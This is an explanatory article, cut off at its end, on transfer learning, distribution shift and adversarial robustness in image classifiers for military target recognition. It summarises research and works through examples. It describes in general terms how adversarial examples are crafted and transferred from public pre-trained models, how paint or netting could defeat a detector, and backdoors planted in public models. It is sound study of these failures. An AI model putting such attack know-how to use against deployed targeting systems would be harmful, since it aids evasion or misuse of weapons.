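# Transfer learning under changing conditions and adversarial attack, and what it means for weapon systems

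## Transfer learning, changed conditions and adversarial attacks explained

Transfer learning is a machine learning technique in which developers take a model trained on one task and adapt it to another. They usually have plenty of data for the first task and little for the second. For example, a developer who wants software to recognise a rare type of vehicle can start with a public model trained on everyday photographs and adjust it with a few hundred pictures of that vehicle. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) observe in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* that most current object detectors, the programs that find and label things in an image, depend on public datasets and pre-trained models.

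Transfer learning is useful to armed forces because they need to recognise equipment of which they have few pictures. But an adapted model can fail in two ways. Conditions may change without anyone trying to fool the model, as when snow falls, a lens blurs or a unit moves to another region. Or an opponent may deliberately alter what the sensor records to make the model err. People often discuss both under the word "robustness", although the two failures have different causes and need different tests.

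### How a model passes from one task to another

An image-recognition network is a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers from the previous one using weights (the values that training adjusts) and passes the result on. The last layer produces a score for each class. Early layers tend to respond to edges, blobs and simple textures, which appear in almost any picture, so a second task can reuse them. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the example of a network that learns to tell aeroplanes from cars using 300 images of each, then serves as the starting point for telling cats from trucks with only 15 images of each.

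Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018) describe the transfer learning procedure in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*. The developer copies the first N − 1 layers of a pre-trained N-layer model, including their weights. The last layer's outputs correspond to the old classes, so the developer replaces it with a new layer that has one output for each new class. The developer then trains this downstream model on the new data while holding the first K layers fixed. There are three ways of transferring, depending on the choice of K.

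If K is N − 1, training changes only the new output layer. Researchers call this linear probing, or transfer with frozen features. It takes the least computation and suits a new task that closely resembles the old one. Wang and colleagues used it to adapt a face recognition model, trained on 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, to recognize 65 different people. Ten photographs of each person were enough for 93.47% accuracy. The same network trained from random weights did little better than guessing, which would be right about 1.5% of the time.

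With a smaller K, training also updates some of the upper layers. This suits a task less like the original, provided there is more training data. Setting K to zero gives full fine-tuning, in which training starts from the copied weights and can change all of them. Wang and colleagues recommend full fine-tuning when the two tasks differ a lot, and it needs the most data of the three approaches.

The distance between tasks can matter a great deal, as work on radar images shows. In *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery*, a study from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, Inkawhich (2025) took a model trained on web photographs and adapted it to synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes. Training only a linear output layer gave an average accuracy of 36.6% over ten recognition tasks, while full fine-tuning gave 70.5%. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA),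 a newer method, did about as well at 71.7%. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, so Inkawhich had to adjust about 1.35 million values instead of 87 million.

Full fine-tuning is not always the safer choice, even with enough data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) compared it with linear probing on ten datasets built to test changed conditions, and reports that full fine-tuning was on average 2% more accurate on familiar data but 7% less accurate on changed data. The proposed reason is that the lower layers change while the new output layer is still learning, which distorts features that had been useful more widely.

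### Why armed forces have so little data

MS COCO, a public collection on which developers routinely pre-train detectors, has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects. Military data is harder to collect, because no army can photograph an opponent's newest vehicle from every side and in every season. Liezenga and colleagues tested their detectors on a military set of 3,316 video frames with 10,683 labelled people and vehicles. European partners recorded it at two sites with T-72 tanks and other armoured vehicles, and only members of the consortium may use it.

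Labelling is also a bottleneck. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies military objects in radar images, attributes the shortage of labelled images to the cost of labelling and the expertise it requires. The available datasets also cover few types of target, and do so unevenly. With so few examples, a network can learn the grainy interference typical of radar images, which doesn't help it recognise targets in new ones. Inkawhich adds that labels are especially scarce across the different sensors that interest the military.

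Transfer learning offers a way round this, and in principle a quick one. *ARMOR* (2026), a paper on detecting cars from the air, assumes the defender already has a pre-trained detector and can label a limited number of images at the place of deployment. Its datasets have fewer than 1,000 training images each, compared with 60,000 images in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset. If so few images are enough, a unit could adapt its detector to a new theatre without collecting another large set of images.

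### Three kinds of changed conditions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. The inputs, such as images, may change, and so may the way they correspond to their correct labels. Handling such a shift requires some assumption about what stays the same. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a textbook chapter, gives an extreme case in which the pictures remain identical but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat, a change that the unlabelled pictures could not reveal.

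In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label, p(y|x), stays the same. The usual example is a camera model trained by day and used at night. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, list other causes, including blurred or vibrating cameras, heavier fog than the designers anticipated, and a car built for American roads but imported to Britain. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, gives the military example of a drone that moves from a dense city to a coast. The correct label for a tank is the same in both places, but the background, light and typical viewing distance may all be new. DSIAC uses "brittleness" to mean the difficulty that systems trained in simulation have in the real world. More generally, a model is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change that a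 competent person would cope with.

Such changes usually occur together. Liezenga and colleagues used a military dataset in which all the aerial footage came from France, in mild weather with some rain, and all the ground-level footage came from Norway, in snowy conditions. They say they would have preferred a mix, because a gap between a detector's aerial and ground-level scores could be due to the viewpoint, the weather or the terrain.

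In concept shift, the inputs look the same but the meaning of the labels changes, so p(y|x) is different. Suppose a detector has learned to mark T-72 tanks as hostile, and friendly troops then capture several and use them. The captured tanks look the same as before, but their correct label has changed. Training on more pictures of T-72s with the old labels would only reinforce the mistake.

Label shift is a change in how common each class is, while the appearance of each class stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, define it as a change in p(y) with p(x|y) fixed. In their example, more patients have pneumonia during an outbreak, but a pneumonia X-ray looks the same as before. They prove that a fixed classifier then keeps the same rates of hits and false alarms within each class. However, if a class becomes rarer,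 the share of the classifier's alarms for it that are correct can fall sharply.

If a detector flags 90% of tanks and wrongly flags 5% of other vehicles, the share of its alarms that are right depends on how common tanks are. When half of 10,000 passing vehicles are tanks, it flags 4,500 tanks and 250 other vehicles, so about 95% of its alarms are right. When only 1 vehicle in 100 is a tank, the same detector flags 90 of the 100 tanks and 495 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so about 15% of its alarms are right. Its overall accuracy, which also counts the vehicles it correctly leaves alone, rises from 92.5% to about 95%, so a single accuracy figure from a test range would not reveal the problem.

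Lipton and colleagues base a remedy on the same fact. If the rates within each class are fixed, the mix can be calculated from the total number of alarms. In the second case the detector flags 5.85% of all vehicles. Subtracting the 5% false-alarm rate and dividing by 0.85 (the gap between 90% and 5%) gives 1% tanks, and nobody has to check a vehicle in the field. The method fails if the tanks also look different. If camouflage cuts the hit rate from 90% to 60%, the estimate will be wrong, and the reason can't be determined from the alarm count alone.

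A vehicle type that was missing from the training data is harder still to handle. Hodge and colleagues count a new class as label shift, but the method of Lipton and colleagues requires every class in the field to have appeared in training. An ordinary classifier with no "none of these" output has to assign a vehicle of the new type to one of its existing classes.

### Confidence and calibration

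Most classifiers attach a confidence to each answer. Calibration is how closely this confidence matches how often the model is right. If a well-calibrated model gives a set of detections 80% confidence, about 80% of them should be correct. Calibration is different from accuracy. If half the vehicles in an area are tanks, a model that gives every vehicle a 50% chance of being a tank is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish tanks from other vehicles.

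Calibration holds only for particular conditions. Suppose the detector above attaches 95% confidence to each alarm, and that this was accurate where half the vehicles were tanks. Where 1 in 100 is a tank, it would still report 95% confidence, but its alarms would be right about 15% of the time. An operator who relies on the reported confidence, or a rule that permits some action above a set confidence, would then be using a figure that no longer applies.

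### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. The standard definition treats it as an optimisation problem. Training relies on a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how far the model's answer on input x is from the correct label y, and adjusts the weights θ to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

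maximise L(θ, x + δ, y), with δ in S,

where S is the set of permitted changes, or perturbation budget. A common budget allows every pixel to change by at most a small amount ε.

The usual way to solve this is projected gradient descent. The attacker calculates whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss, changes it slightly in that direction, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Without a budget the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a tank with a picture of a bus. The right way to measure the budget is less clear. Wang and colleagues preferred an index of visible distortion to a pixel-by-pixel limit because it better matches what people notice. Attacks on real objects face physical limits. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes an attack that used black and white stickers to mislead a road-sign classifier,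 and such alterations have to keep working as distance, angle and light change. On a military vehicle, the budget might be the area that someone can cover with paint or tape.

Attacks also differ in their aim. A non-targeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, which is enough for someone hiding a tank. A targeted attack must produce one particular wrong answer, such as identifying a bus as a tank. Targeted attacks are generally harder, but could do much more harm when the model is part of a weapon.

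How much the attacker knows also matters. White-box access means full knowledge of the model, including its weights. According to NIST, researchers make this generous assumption mainly to test systems against the worst case. With black-box access, the attacker can at most submit inputs and read the outputs. Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to NIST. But an opponent will seldom be able to run even that many test images through another army's targeting software. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing a model's design but not its weights.

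### Transfer learning and attack transferability

An attacker without access to the target model can train or obtain a substitute, make adversarial examples on it with full white-box access, and try them on the target, where they often work too. This tendency of adversarial examples to work on other models is called attack transferability. It is distinct from transfer learning, which is a method developers use to build models, and it appears even between models that separate teams trained from scratch. NIST cites research suggesting that different models draw similar boundaries between classes. Transferred attacks are usually weaker than direct ones. A network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack kept 64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against transferred examples and 46% against white-box ones.

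When a downstream model contains layers from a public pre-trained model, an attacker can use the public model as a substitute that shares part of the target's network. Wang and colleagues' attacks exploit this overlap. NIST also points out that whoever supplies a public model may have planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger.

### Why resistance to change and resistance to attack are different properties

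Robustness to distribution shift is about how often the model errs on average under the new conditions, whereas adversarial robustness is about its worst-case performance, when an attacker makes the most damaging change to each input that the budget allows.

An attack can change a model's output far more than random noise of the same size. Imagine a simple model that adds up 10,000 pixel values, each with a weight of +1 or −1, and labels the picture "tank" if the total is above a threshold. Random noise that moves every pixel up or down by one unit mostly cancels out, and typically shifts the total by about 100, the square root of 10,000. An attacker who knows the weights can move each pixel by one unit in the harmful direction and shift the total by 10,000. If a picture's total is 1,000 above the threshold, the noise is very unlikely to change the label, but the attack will. Real networks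 are more complicated, but an attacker can use the gradient calculation to align many small changes in a similar way. A model can therefore pass every test with rain, blur and sensor noise and still misclassify an image after a deliberate change smaller than any of those.

Protection against attack does not carry over to weather either. The guarantee that Mądry and colleagues aim for covers every change within the budget but no others, and snowfall can turn dark pixels nearly white, far beyond any small ε. Improving one property may even weaken the other. Adversarial training, which feeds a model adversarial examples with their correct labels, usually lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs, according to NIST.

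In practice, adversarial attacks can be hard to distinguish from changed conditions, because opponents do not always use optimisation. NIST cites a study of 4,600 web pages that a commercial detector of fraudulent pages had marked as uncertain. About 100 were adversarial, and they used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring. Smoke, netting and decoys are the military equivalents. Each looks like an ordinary change of conditions, and a developer can test for it that way, by adding smoke or netting at random and measuring the average loss of accuracy. But an opponent who can observe which arrangement of netting defeats the detector will keep using it, and the test average will then understate the harm.

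## Theory: how far learning carries over to new conditions

A model's accuracy in one setting implies nothing about its accuracy in another unless something connects the two settings. Theorists have proposed several such connections, but most of their results concern accidental change and rest on assumptions that an opponent may be able to break.

### A ceiling on error in a new setting

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider a model that sorts inputs into two classes. It learns from labelled examples in one setting, the source domain, and then works in another, the target domain. Their example is a spam filter that learns from one group's email and then serves a new user. With large enough samples, their bound is

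target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ.

The source error is the share of wrong answers in the old setting. The divergence, d, measures how much the source and target inputs differ for models of the chosen type. Any two such models will give different answers on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares for any pair of models, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any single model of that type can achieve.

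Suppose a model that separates tanks from trucks misclassifies 5% of summer pictures. Among pairs of models of its type, the pair whose rate of disagreement changes most between seasons disagrees on 10% of summer pictures and 40% of winter ones, so half the divergence is 0.30. The best single model for both seasons misclassifies 1% of pictures in each, so λ is 0.02. The first model's error on winter pictures is therefore at most 0.05 + 0.30 + 0.02 = 0.37.

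The proof follows the same steps. In summer, the model in use and the best joint model can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which is at most 6% of the time. By the definition of the divergence, they disagree at most 30 percentage points more often in winter, so at most 36% of the time. In winter, the model in use can be wrong only where it disagrees with the joint model or where the joint model is wrong too. The joint model's winter errors add 1%, so the model in use is wrong at most 37% of the time in winter.

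This is only an upper bound, and the real winter error could be 4% or 35%. The divergence depends on the pair of models that the change affects most, and the model in use may differ greatly from both. For instance, snow on the ground may barely affect a model that doesn't use the background.

Ben-David and colleagues tested their theory on Amazon reviews, training models to tell positive reviews from negative ones for one type of product and testing them on clothing. For models trained on reviews of books or DVDs, the distance alone was well above ½, the error rate of a coin toss. But the bound roughly tracked the real error, which was higher when the training products were more distant from clothing. The bound may therefore help a developer choose between sources of training data, even when it is a poor guide to the accuracy to expect.

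### Why the ceiling is hard to calculate

A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a second model to tell source pictures from target pictures. If it succeeds, the domains are far apart. But Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a lower bound on the divergence. A valid ceiling on target error needs an upper bound, which is computationally intractable to find for the models they used.

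The full theorem also has a term for sampling error, which grows with the flexibility of the model. For their simple review classifier and 5,000 unlabelled reviews of each product, this term alone is nearly 10, although no error rate can exceed 1. They say they had far too little data for meaningful numbers. The problem is likely to be worse for image networks, which have millions of weights.

Estimating λ requires labelled examples from the target domain, and a developer with enough of them would not need to adapt a source model. For the reviews, Ben-David and colleagues treated λ as negligible because words of praise mean much the same for a book as for a coat.

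When the two settings have no such connection, the guarantee disappears. In the textbook case of swapped cat and dog labels, the pictures stay the same, so the divergence is zero. But a model with 5% error before the change has 95% error after it. Every model's two error rates add up to 1, so λ is 1 and the ceiling on the error after the change is 1.05. The captured tanks in the previous section are a partial version of the same problem.

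A few labelled target examples can help, and Ben-David and colleagues calculate how much weight to give them when training on source and target data together. Using figures close to those of the review data, they find that with more than about 3,130 labelled target examples, it is better to ignore the source data, however much there is. A military unit with a few hundred labelled pictures would be well below a threshold of that size.

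The inequality holds for any target conditions, including ones an opponent has chosen. But an opponent can invalidate the divergence estimate, which assumes that the unlabelled target pictures are independent samples from the conditions the model will meet. If the opponent changes the netting in April, pictures taken in March no longer represent those conditions, and the true divergence changes, perhaps along with λ. The second model may also fail to detect small adversarial alterations, in which case the estimated divergence stays low while the true divergence is high.

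### How fine-tuning can damage good features

The bound does not account for how a developer adapted the model, which can make a large difference. Kumar and colleagues explain why in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using a two-layer linear network whose prediction is vᵀBx. The pre-trained layer B turns the input x into a smaller set of features, and the output layer v weights them. Linear probing freezes B and adjusts only v, whereas full fine-tuning adjusts both.

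Training changes B only in directions that occur in the training inputs, so B still maps any pattern absent from those inputs to the same features as before. Meanwhile, v adapts to the changed features and gives the wrong weight to the unchanged ones.

For example, suppose the correct answer is x₁ + x₂ and the pre-trained layer computes b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the correct output weight v is 1. Suppose also that x₂ is 0 in every training example. Linear probing finds v = 1, which gives the correct answer for all inputs, even those where x₂ is not 0. Full fine-tuning usually starts from a random or zero output layer, so let v start at 0. Gradient descent in small steps then raises v and b₁ together until their product is 1, at about v = 0.79 and b₁ = 1.27. The model now fits every training example exactly, but b₂ is still 1, so when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

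The main theorem generalises this by giving a lower bound on the error of full fine-tuning on inputs unlike the training data. The bound rises with the distance between the initial output layer and the correct one. It holds throughout training, so stopping early does not remove the problem. As the pre-trained features approach perfection, the error of linear probing on these inputs becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On inputs like the training data, full fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct flaws in the features.

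The problem in this example disappears if v starts at 1, because the model then already fits the data and training does not change b₁. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training the last layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. Their proof that this works covers only perfect features, but they also tested the method on real networks and ten kinds of changed data. In one test, the networks were trained on sketches of objects and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings. In another, they were trained to classify places, such as hospitals, in satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

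| Method | Average, familiar data | Average, changed data | Satellite images, North America | Satellite images, Africa and Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% | 56.5% | 32.0% |
| Frozen features | 82.9% | 66.2% | 49.1% | 36.6% |
| Last layer first, then all layers | 85.7% | 68.9% | 51.8% | 36.8% |

The averages support the theory. But in the satellite test, the closest of the ten to military use, full fine-tuning lost more than 24 percentage points when the continent changed, and the better methods recovered fewer than 5 of them.

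Kumar and colleagues also checked the proposed mechanism. On a set of animal pictures, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of changed images by 0.0167. The difference is modest but in the predicted direction. Training the last layer first reduced both figures to about 0.001.

Freezing the features is better only when the features are good and the shift is large. With a weaker pre-trained model, full fine-tuning did better on the changed animal pictures, at 71% against 66%. It also did better, at 92.3% against 82.7%, on a test set that closely resembles the training data. Full fine-tuning did much better in Inkawhich's radar experiments too, which fits this pattern because features learned from web photographs are a poor match for radar.

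"Good features" here means features that work in both the old and the new conditions. Pre-trained features plausibly do so if the pre-training data included both. A large public collection will contain plenty of snow, dusk and foreign streets, but not a decoy that an opponent designed last month. A developer who freezes the features to protect against weather is relying on the opponent's vehicles continuing to look like things in the collection.

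### Why small alterations can fool a model

Feature distortion concerns patterns that are missing from the training data. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traces adversarial examples to patterns that are present in the data and help a model classify it.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" defines a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number. With the two classes written as y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to point to the right class. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A useful, non-robust feature helps on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so it does not favor robust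 features over non-robust ones.

A classifier might use two measurements to tell tanks from trucks. The first describes the vehicle's outline and averages +1 for tanks and −1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 1. The second describes a faint texture and averages +0.1 for tanks and −0.1 for trucks, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The texture is a much better guide because the classes almost never overlap on it. If both measurements follow a normal distribution, the most accurate classifier adds the outline to 250 times the texture. A typical tank scores 1 + 25 = 26. An attacker who lowers the texture by 0.2 reduces the score to 1 − 25 = −24, so the classifier labels the tank a truck. A classifier that used the outline alone would be right about 84% of the time, and an attacker who could shift the outline by the same 0.2 would reduce that only to about 79%.

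Ilyas and colleagues prove a general version of this for normally distributed data. The more the distances that matter for telling the classes apart differ from the distance that limits the attacker, the more vulnerable the model is. Here, adversarial training amounts to treating the texture as noisier than it is, which lowers accuracy somewhat.

Their main experiment tests whether real networks use such features. They altered each training image from the ten classes of CIFAR-10 slightly, so that an ordinary network put it in a different class. For example, the network might classify a picture of a dog as a cat, though a person would still see a dog. They then gave each picture the label of its new class, "cat" in this example, and trained a new network on thousands of these pictures, which all looked mislabelled to a person. The new network classified 63.3% of unaltered test images correctly,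 compared with 10% for guessing. It still reached 43.7% when the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, so that the features a person could see consistently indicated the wrong class. The tiny alterations must therefore have carried real information about the classes.

This would also explain why an attack designed for one network can transfer to others. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar non-robust features, which the same alteration can exploit. When Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures, transferred attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those pictures. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives an army limited protection against an opponent who has pictures similar to those the model was trained on.

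Ilyas and colleagues noted that their account does not cover every adversarial example. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelling experiment with similar results, then measured how many attacks work in another way. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points. If an altered image fooled the original but barely affected the copies, they classed it as a "bug", a blind spot of that one network. When the attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255 of its range, about 64% of successful attacks were bugs by their loosest threshold, compared with 0.2% at 8/255.

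Bugs are also fragile. Crawford and colleagues built images that fooled one network but none of its copies, then applied random crops, flips, small rotations and colour changes. The network then labelled about 86% of them correctly, whereas it still gave ordinary adversarial examples the false label about 95% of the time. Someone who paints a vehicle to fool a classifier can't control the camera's angle or the light, and probably can't examine the model. Non-robust features are therefore likely to matter more in the field than bugs.

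Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the data by rebuilding the training images using only the features of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on these images gave some resistance to attack. In the replication by Crawford and colleagues, however, a network trained this way kept only 2.0% accuracy under attack at 8/255, against 61.6% for the adversarially trained one, because it had learned non-robust features again from the cleaned images. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) suggest in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that this happens because many non-robust features are entangled with the robust ones, so data that contains one kind tends to contain the other.

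Even robust features are reliable only within the perturbation budget. The outline in the example above still works after a change of 0.2, but a tarpaulin over the hull would make it unreliable.

### How much robustness a downstream model inherits

A developer who freezes the copied layers also keeps their weaknesses. In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Georgi and colleagues (2022) prove two results about how these weaknesses limit the downstream model. They write the model as Wg(x), where g(x) is the frozen features and W is the new output layer.

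The first theorem uses a sensitivity score. To calculate it, the developer searches for the permitted alteration that moves each picture's features furthest, then averages those distances. Apart from sampling error, the extra loss that an attacker can cause is at most this score multiplied by a measure of the size of W and a constant. The score requires no labels, so a developer can calculate it before training the output layer.

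The second theorem concerns a single picture. Suppose the model scores "tank" 6 points above "truck", its only other class, and the two classes' weights in W are a distance of 3 apart. If no permitted alteration can move the features by more than 6 ÷ 3 = 2, the label cannot change. If some alteration moves them by 2.5, the theorem does not determine whether the label changes, because that also depends on the direction of the movement.

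Nern and colleagues tested this on models adversarially trained on a large dataset. They adapted one, pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, to three new tasks using ordinary images. Its sensitivity score on ImageNet was 1.27.

| New task | Sensitivity score before adaptation | Frozen features, normal images | Frozen features, under attack | Full fine-tuning, under attack | Last layer first, under attack |
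|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Image (photographs of scenes) | 2.7 | 91.2% | 85.3% | 85.8% | 85.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 15.7 | 92.4% | 15.8% | 38.4% | 44.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | 53.2 | 87.2% | 0% | 63.5% | 73.9% |

With frozen features, the model kept its resistance to attacks on scenes but lost nearly all of it on the other two tasks, consistent with the scores. Nern and colleagues attribute the loss to a distribution shift that was not itself an attack, since the small images had to be enlarged to the model's input size. Accuracy on normal images was still around 90%, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the loss.

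The sensitivity score did not predict what happened when training also changed the copied layers. For a second model, pre-trained on CIFAR-100 and adapted to CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was 42.2% with frozen features, 3.9% with full fine-tuning, and 1.4% when the last layer was trained before the rest. Training the last layer first, which Kumar and colleagues recommend for changed conditions, was the best option against attack in one case and the worst in another. Neither theorem by Nern and colleagues can be used to predict which will happen.

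*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) shows that, in a simplified network, adversarial pre-training can produce features that make the downstream model robust even though its last layer is trained only on clean data. Ordinary pre-training can leave the downstream model vulnerable even when it finds the best possible solution to the pre-training task. The proof assumes that the downstream inputs are combinations of the same basic patterns as the pre-training inputs.

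Unlike the results on accidental change, these theorems allow for an opponent who picks the worst alteration to each picture, provided the opponent stays within the budget. They also require the true worst case, and a developer who searches for it with a particular attack may miss a stronger one. The results for small pictures show that a good score on one set of images may not hold for the next.

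### Bounds for models trained to expect a shift

A developer can prepare a model for a range of new conditions during training. In *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) derive bounds for ordinary training and for two methods that do this. They measure the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the old data would have to move to match the new data.

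For ordinary training, the shift adds L × D to the bound, where D is the distance between the old and new data and L is the most the loss can change when an input moves by one unit. Li and colleagues give an example in which the loss grows by exactly this amount, so no general bound of this form can be lower.

Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the worst average loss over all conditions within a chosen radius r of the training data. The bound then counts only the part of the shift beyond r, but adds a penalty that grows with r. Robust satisficing allows a somewhat higher loss on the training data so that the loss grows more slowly as conditions move away from it. In the bound, this replaces L with a smaller number and adds a different penalty.

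Their example shows that the second method, robust satisficing, can do worse when conditions stay the same. The model has one adjustable number, x, between 0 and 1, and its loss is |1 − xz|, where z is 1 during training. Ordinary training sets x to 1, which gives no loss. If z then rises to 3, the loss is 2. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 sets x to 0.4. The loss is then only 0.2 at z = 3, but 0.6 if z stays at 1.

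Neither distributionally robust optimisation nor robust satisficing does well without some knowledge of how conditions will change. According to Li and colleagues, reliable learning under arbitrary unknown shifts is generally impossible. Their bounds favour distributionally robust optimisation when the size of the shift is known but its direction is not. Robust satisficing can be better when the direction is known and the developer has greatly underestimated the size. They apply the methods to stock-keeping problems, where a planner may well know that demand will rise but not by how much.

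An opponent can choose both the size and the direction of the shift. Li and colleagues note that distributionally robust optimisation may have the advantage when the shift goes in the worst possible direction, since it prepares for that case, but it protects fully only against shifts within its radius. The bounds also assume that a small change in the input can cause only a limited change in the loss. Adversarial examples show that this limit can be very high for ordinary image networks, so L × D may be too large to be useful even for a shift that a person would not notice.

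## Benchmark tests under changed conditions

The theoretical upper limits on error are seldom close to a model's real error, so researchers also measure that error directly. They keep the task fixed, change conditions such as the place, season or camera, and compare accuracy before and after. A benchmark is a shared set of these tests that lets teams compare their models. The benchmarks below deal almost entirely with accidental change.

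### Measuring the effect of a change

*WILDS* (2020) is a collection of ten datasets with changes that occur in real use. In one of them, a model learns to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from more than 200 automatic wildlife cameras. It then has to recognise them in photographs from other cameras, where the angle, light and vegetation differ. Standard image networks did much worse in the new conditions on this task and on three others:

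| Task | What changes | Score in familiar conditions | Score in new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal species in wildlife photographs | Camera | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| Wheat heads in photographs of fields | Place and time | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| Land use in satellite images | Year and region | 48.6 | 32.3 |

The tumour and wheat scores are average accuracies. The score for animals gives rare species as much weight as common ones, and the score for satellite images is the accuracy in the region where the model does worst.

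A score can also fall because the new pictures are harder. The wheat models learned from pictures of European fields and were tested on finding wheat heads in North American ones. If wheat grew more densely in North America, even a model trained on North American pictures would miss more heads. To rule this out, *WILDS* trained a second model on pictures from both places and tested both models on North American pictures. The mixed model scored 63.3% and the model trained only on European pictures scored 49.6%, so the gap comes from unfamiliar conditions and not from harder pictures.

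They also kept only changes that caused a large drop in accuracy. For example, they left out a test of object recognition for self-driving cars in different locations because accuracy hardly fell. The table therefore shows how much a new camera or region can reduce accuracy, which may be more than it usually does.

Three special training methods were tested, and they did not solve the problem. They use information about which camera, hospital or region each picture came from, and one of them, a form of distributionally robust optimisation, concentrates on the group with the worst results. On the satellite images these methods scored between 30.0% and 31.7%, slightly below ordinary training. They clearly helped on only one of the ten datasets, which concerned toxic comments online.

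### Effective robustness

Much of the research on changed conditions uses ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers have built several variants of its test set. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-R contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, and ImageNet-Sketch contains drawings. ObjectNet shows everyday objects in varied scenes. ImageNet-A contains real photographs that ResNet-50, a common network, misclassified. These sets are still in use, and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) includes four of the five.

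Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models. On ImageNet-V2, a model's ordinary accuracy predicted its accuracy on the new pictures almost perfectly. This makes it hard to tell whether a model does well under changed conditions because it resists change or because it is better in general. Taori and colleagues therefore define effective robustness as

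ρ = accuracy under shift − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β gives the accuracy under shift that one would expect from a standard model with the same ordinary accuracy. They estimate β by fitting a line to the results of standard models, after rescaling the accuracies so that the relation is close to straight.

In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% on the changed pictures and another's from 90% to 76%. If standard models with 80% ordinary accuracy usually reach 70% on the changed pictures, and those with 90% usually reach 80%, then the first model's effective robustness is 75 − 70 = 5 points and the second's is 76 − 80 = −4 points. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the changed pictures.

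A change to a model can increase its effective robustness while making it less accurate under both the original and the changed conditions. Adversarial training did this in a video test that scored models on their worst answer among neighbouring frames. The adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one set of videos, so their answers varied less from frame to frame than their ordinary accuracy would suggest. But for ResNet-50 networks, adversarial training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by an average of 8.5 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in accuracy under shift that a method causes.

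Most methods for improving robustness did not help with natural changes, such as a new collection of photographs. Good results on simulated noise, blur or fog predicted good results on natural changes only weakly, if at all. A developer who adds artificial fog to test pictures learns little about how a model will perform in a new place or with a new camera. Only a larger and more varied training set helped with several natural changes, and it did not always help. A network trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of 1.5 points on ImageNet-V2, while one trained on 300 million pictures from a Google collection scored −0.23.

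### What pre-training on images and text added

A much larger gain came with CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on pictures and their captions from the web. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a caption. Training makes the two lists similar when the picture and caption belong together. To classify a picture, a developer writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a lemon", and the model picks the caption whose list is most similar to the picture's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples of the new task.

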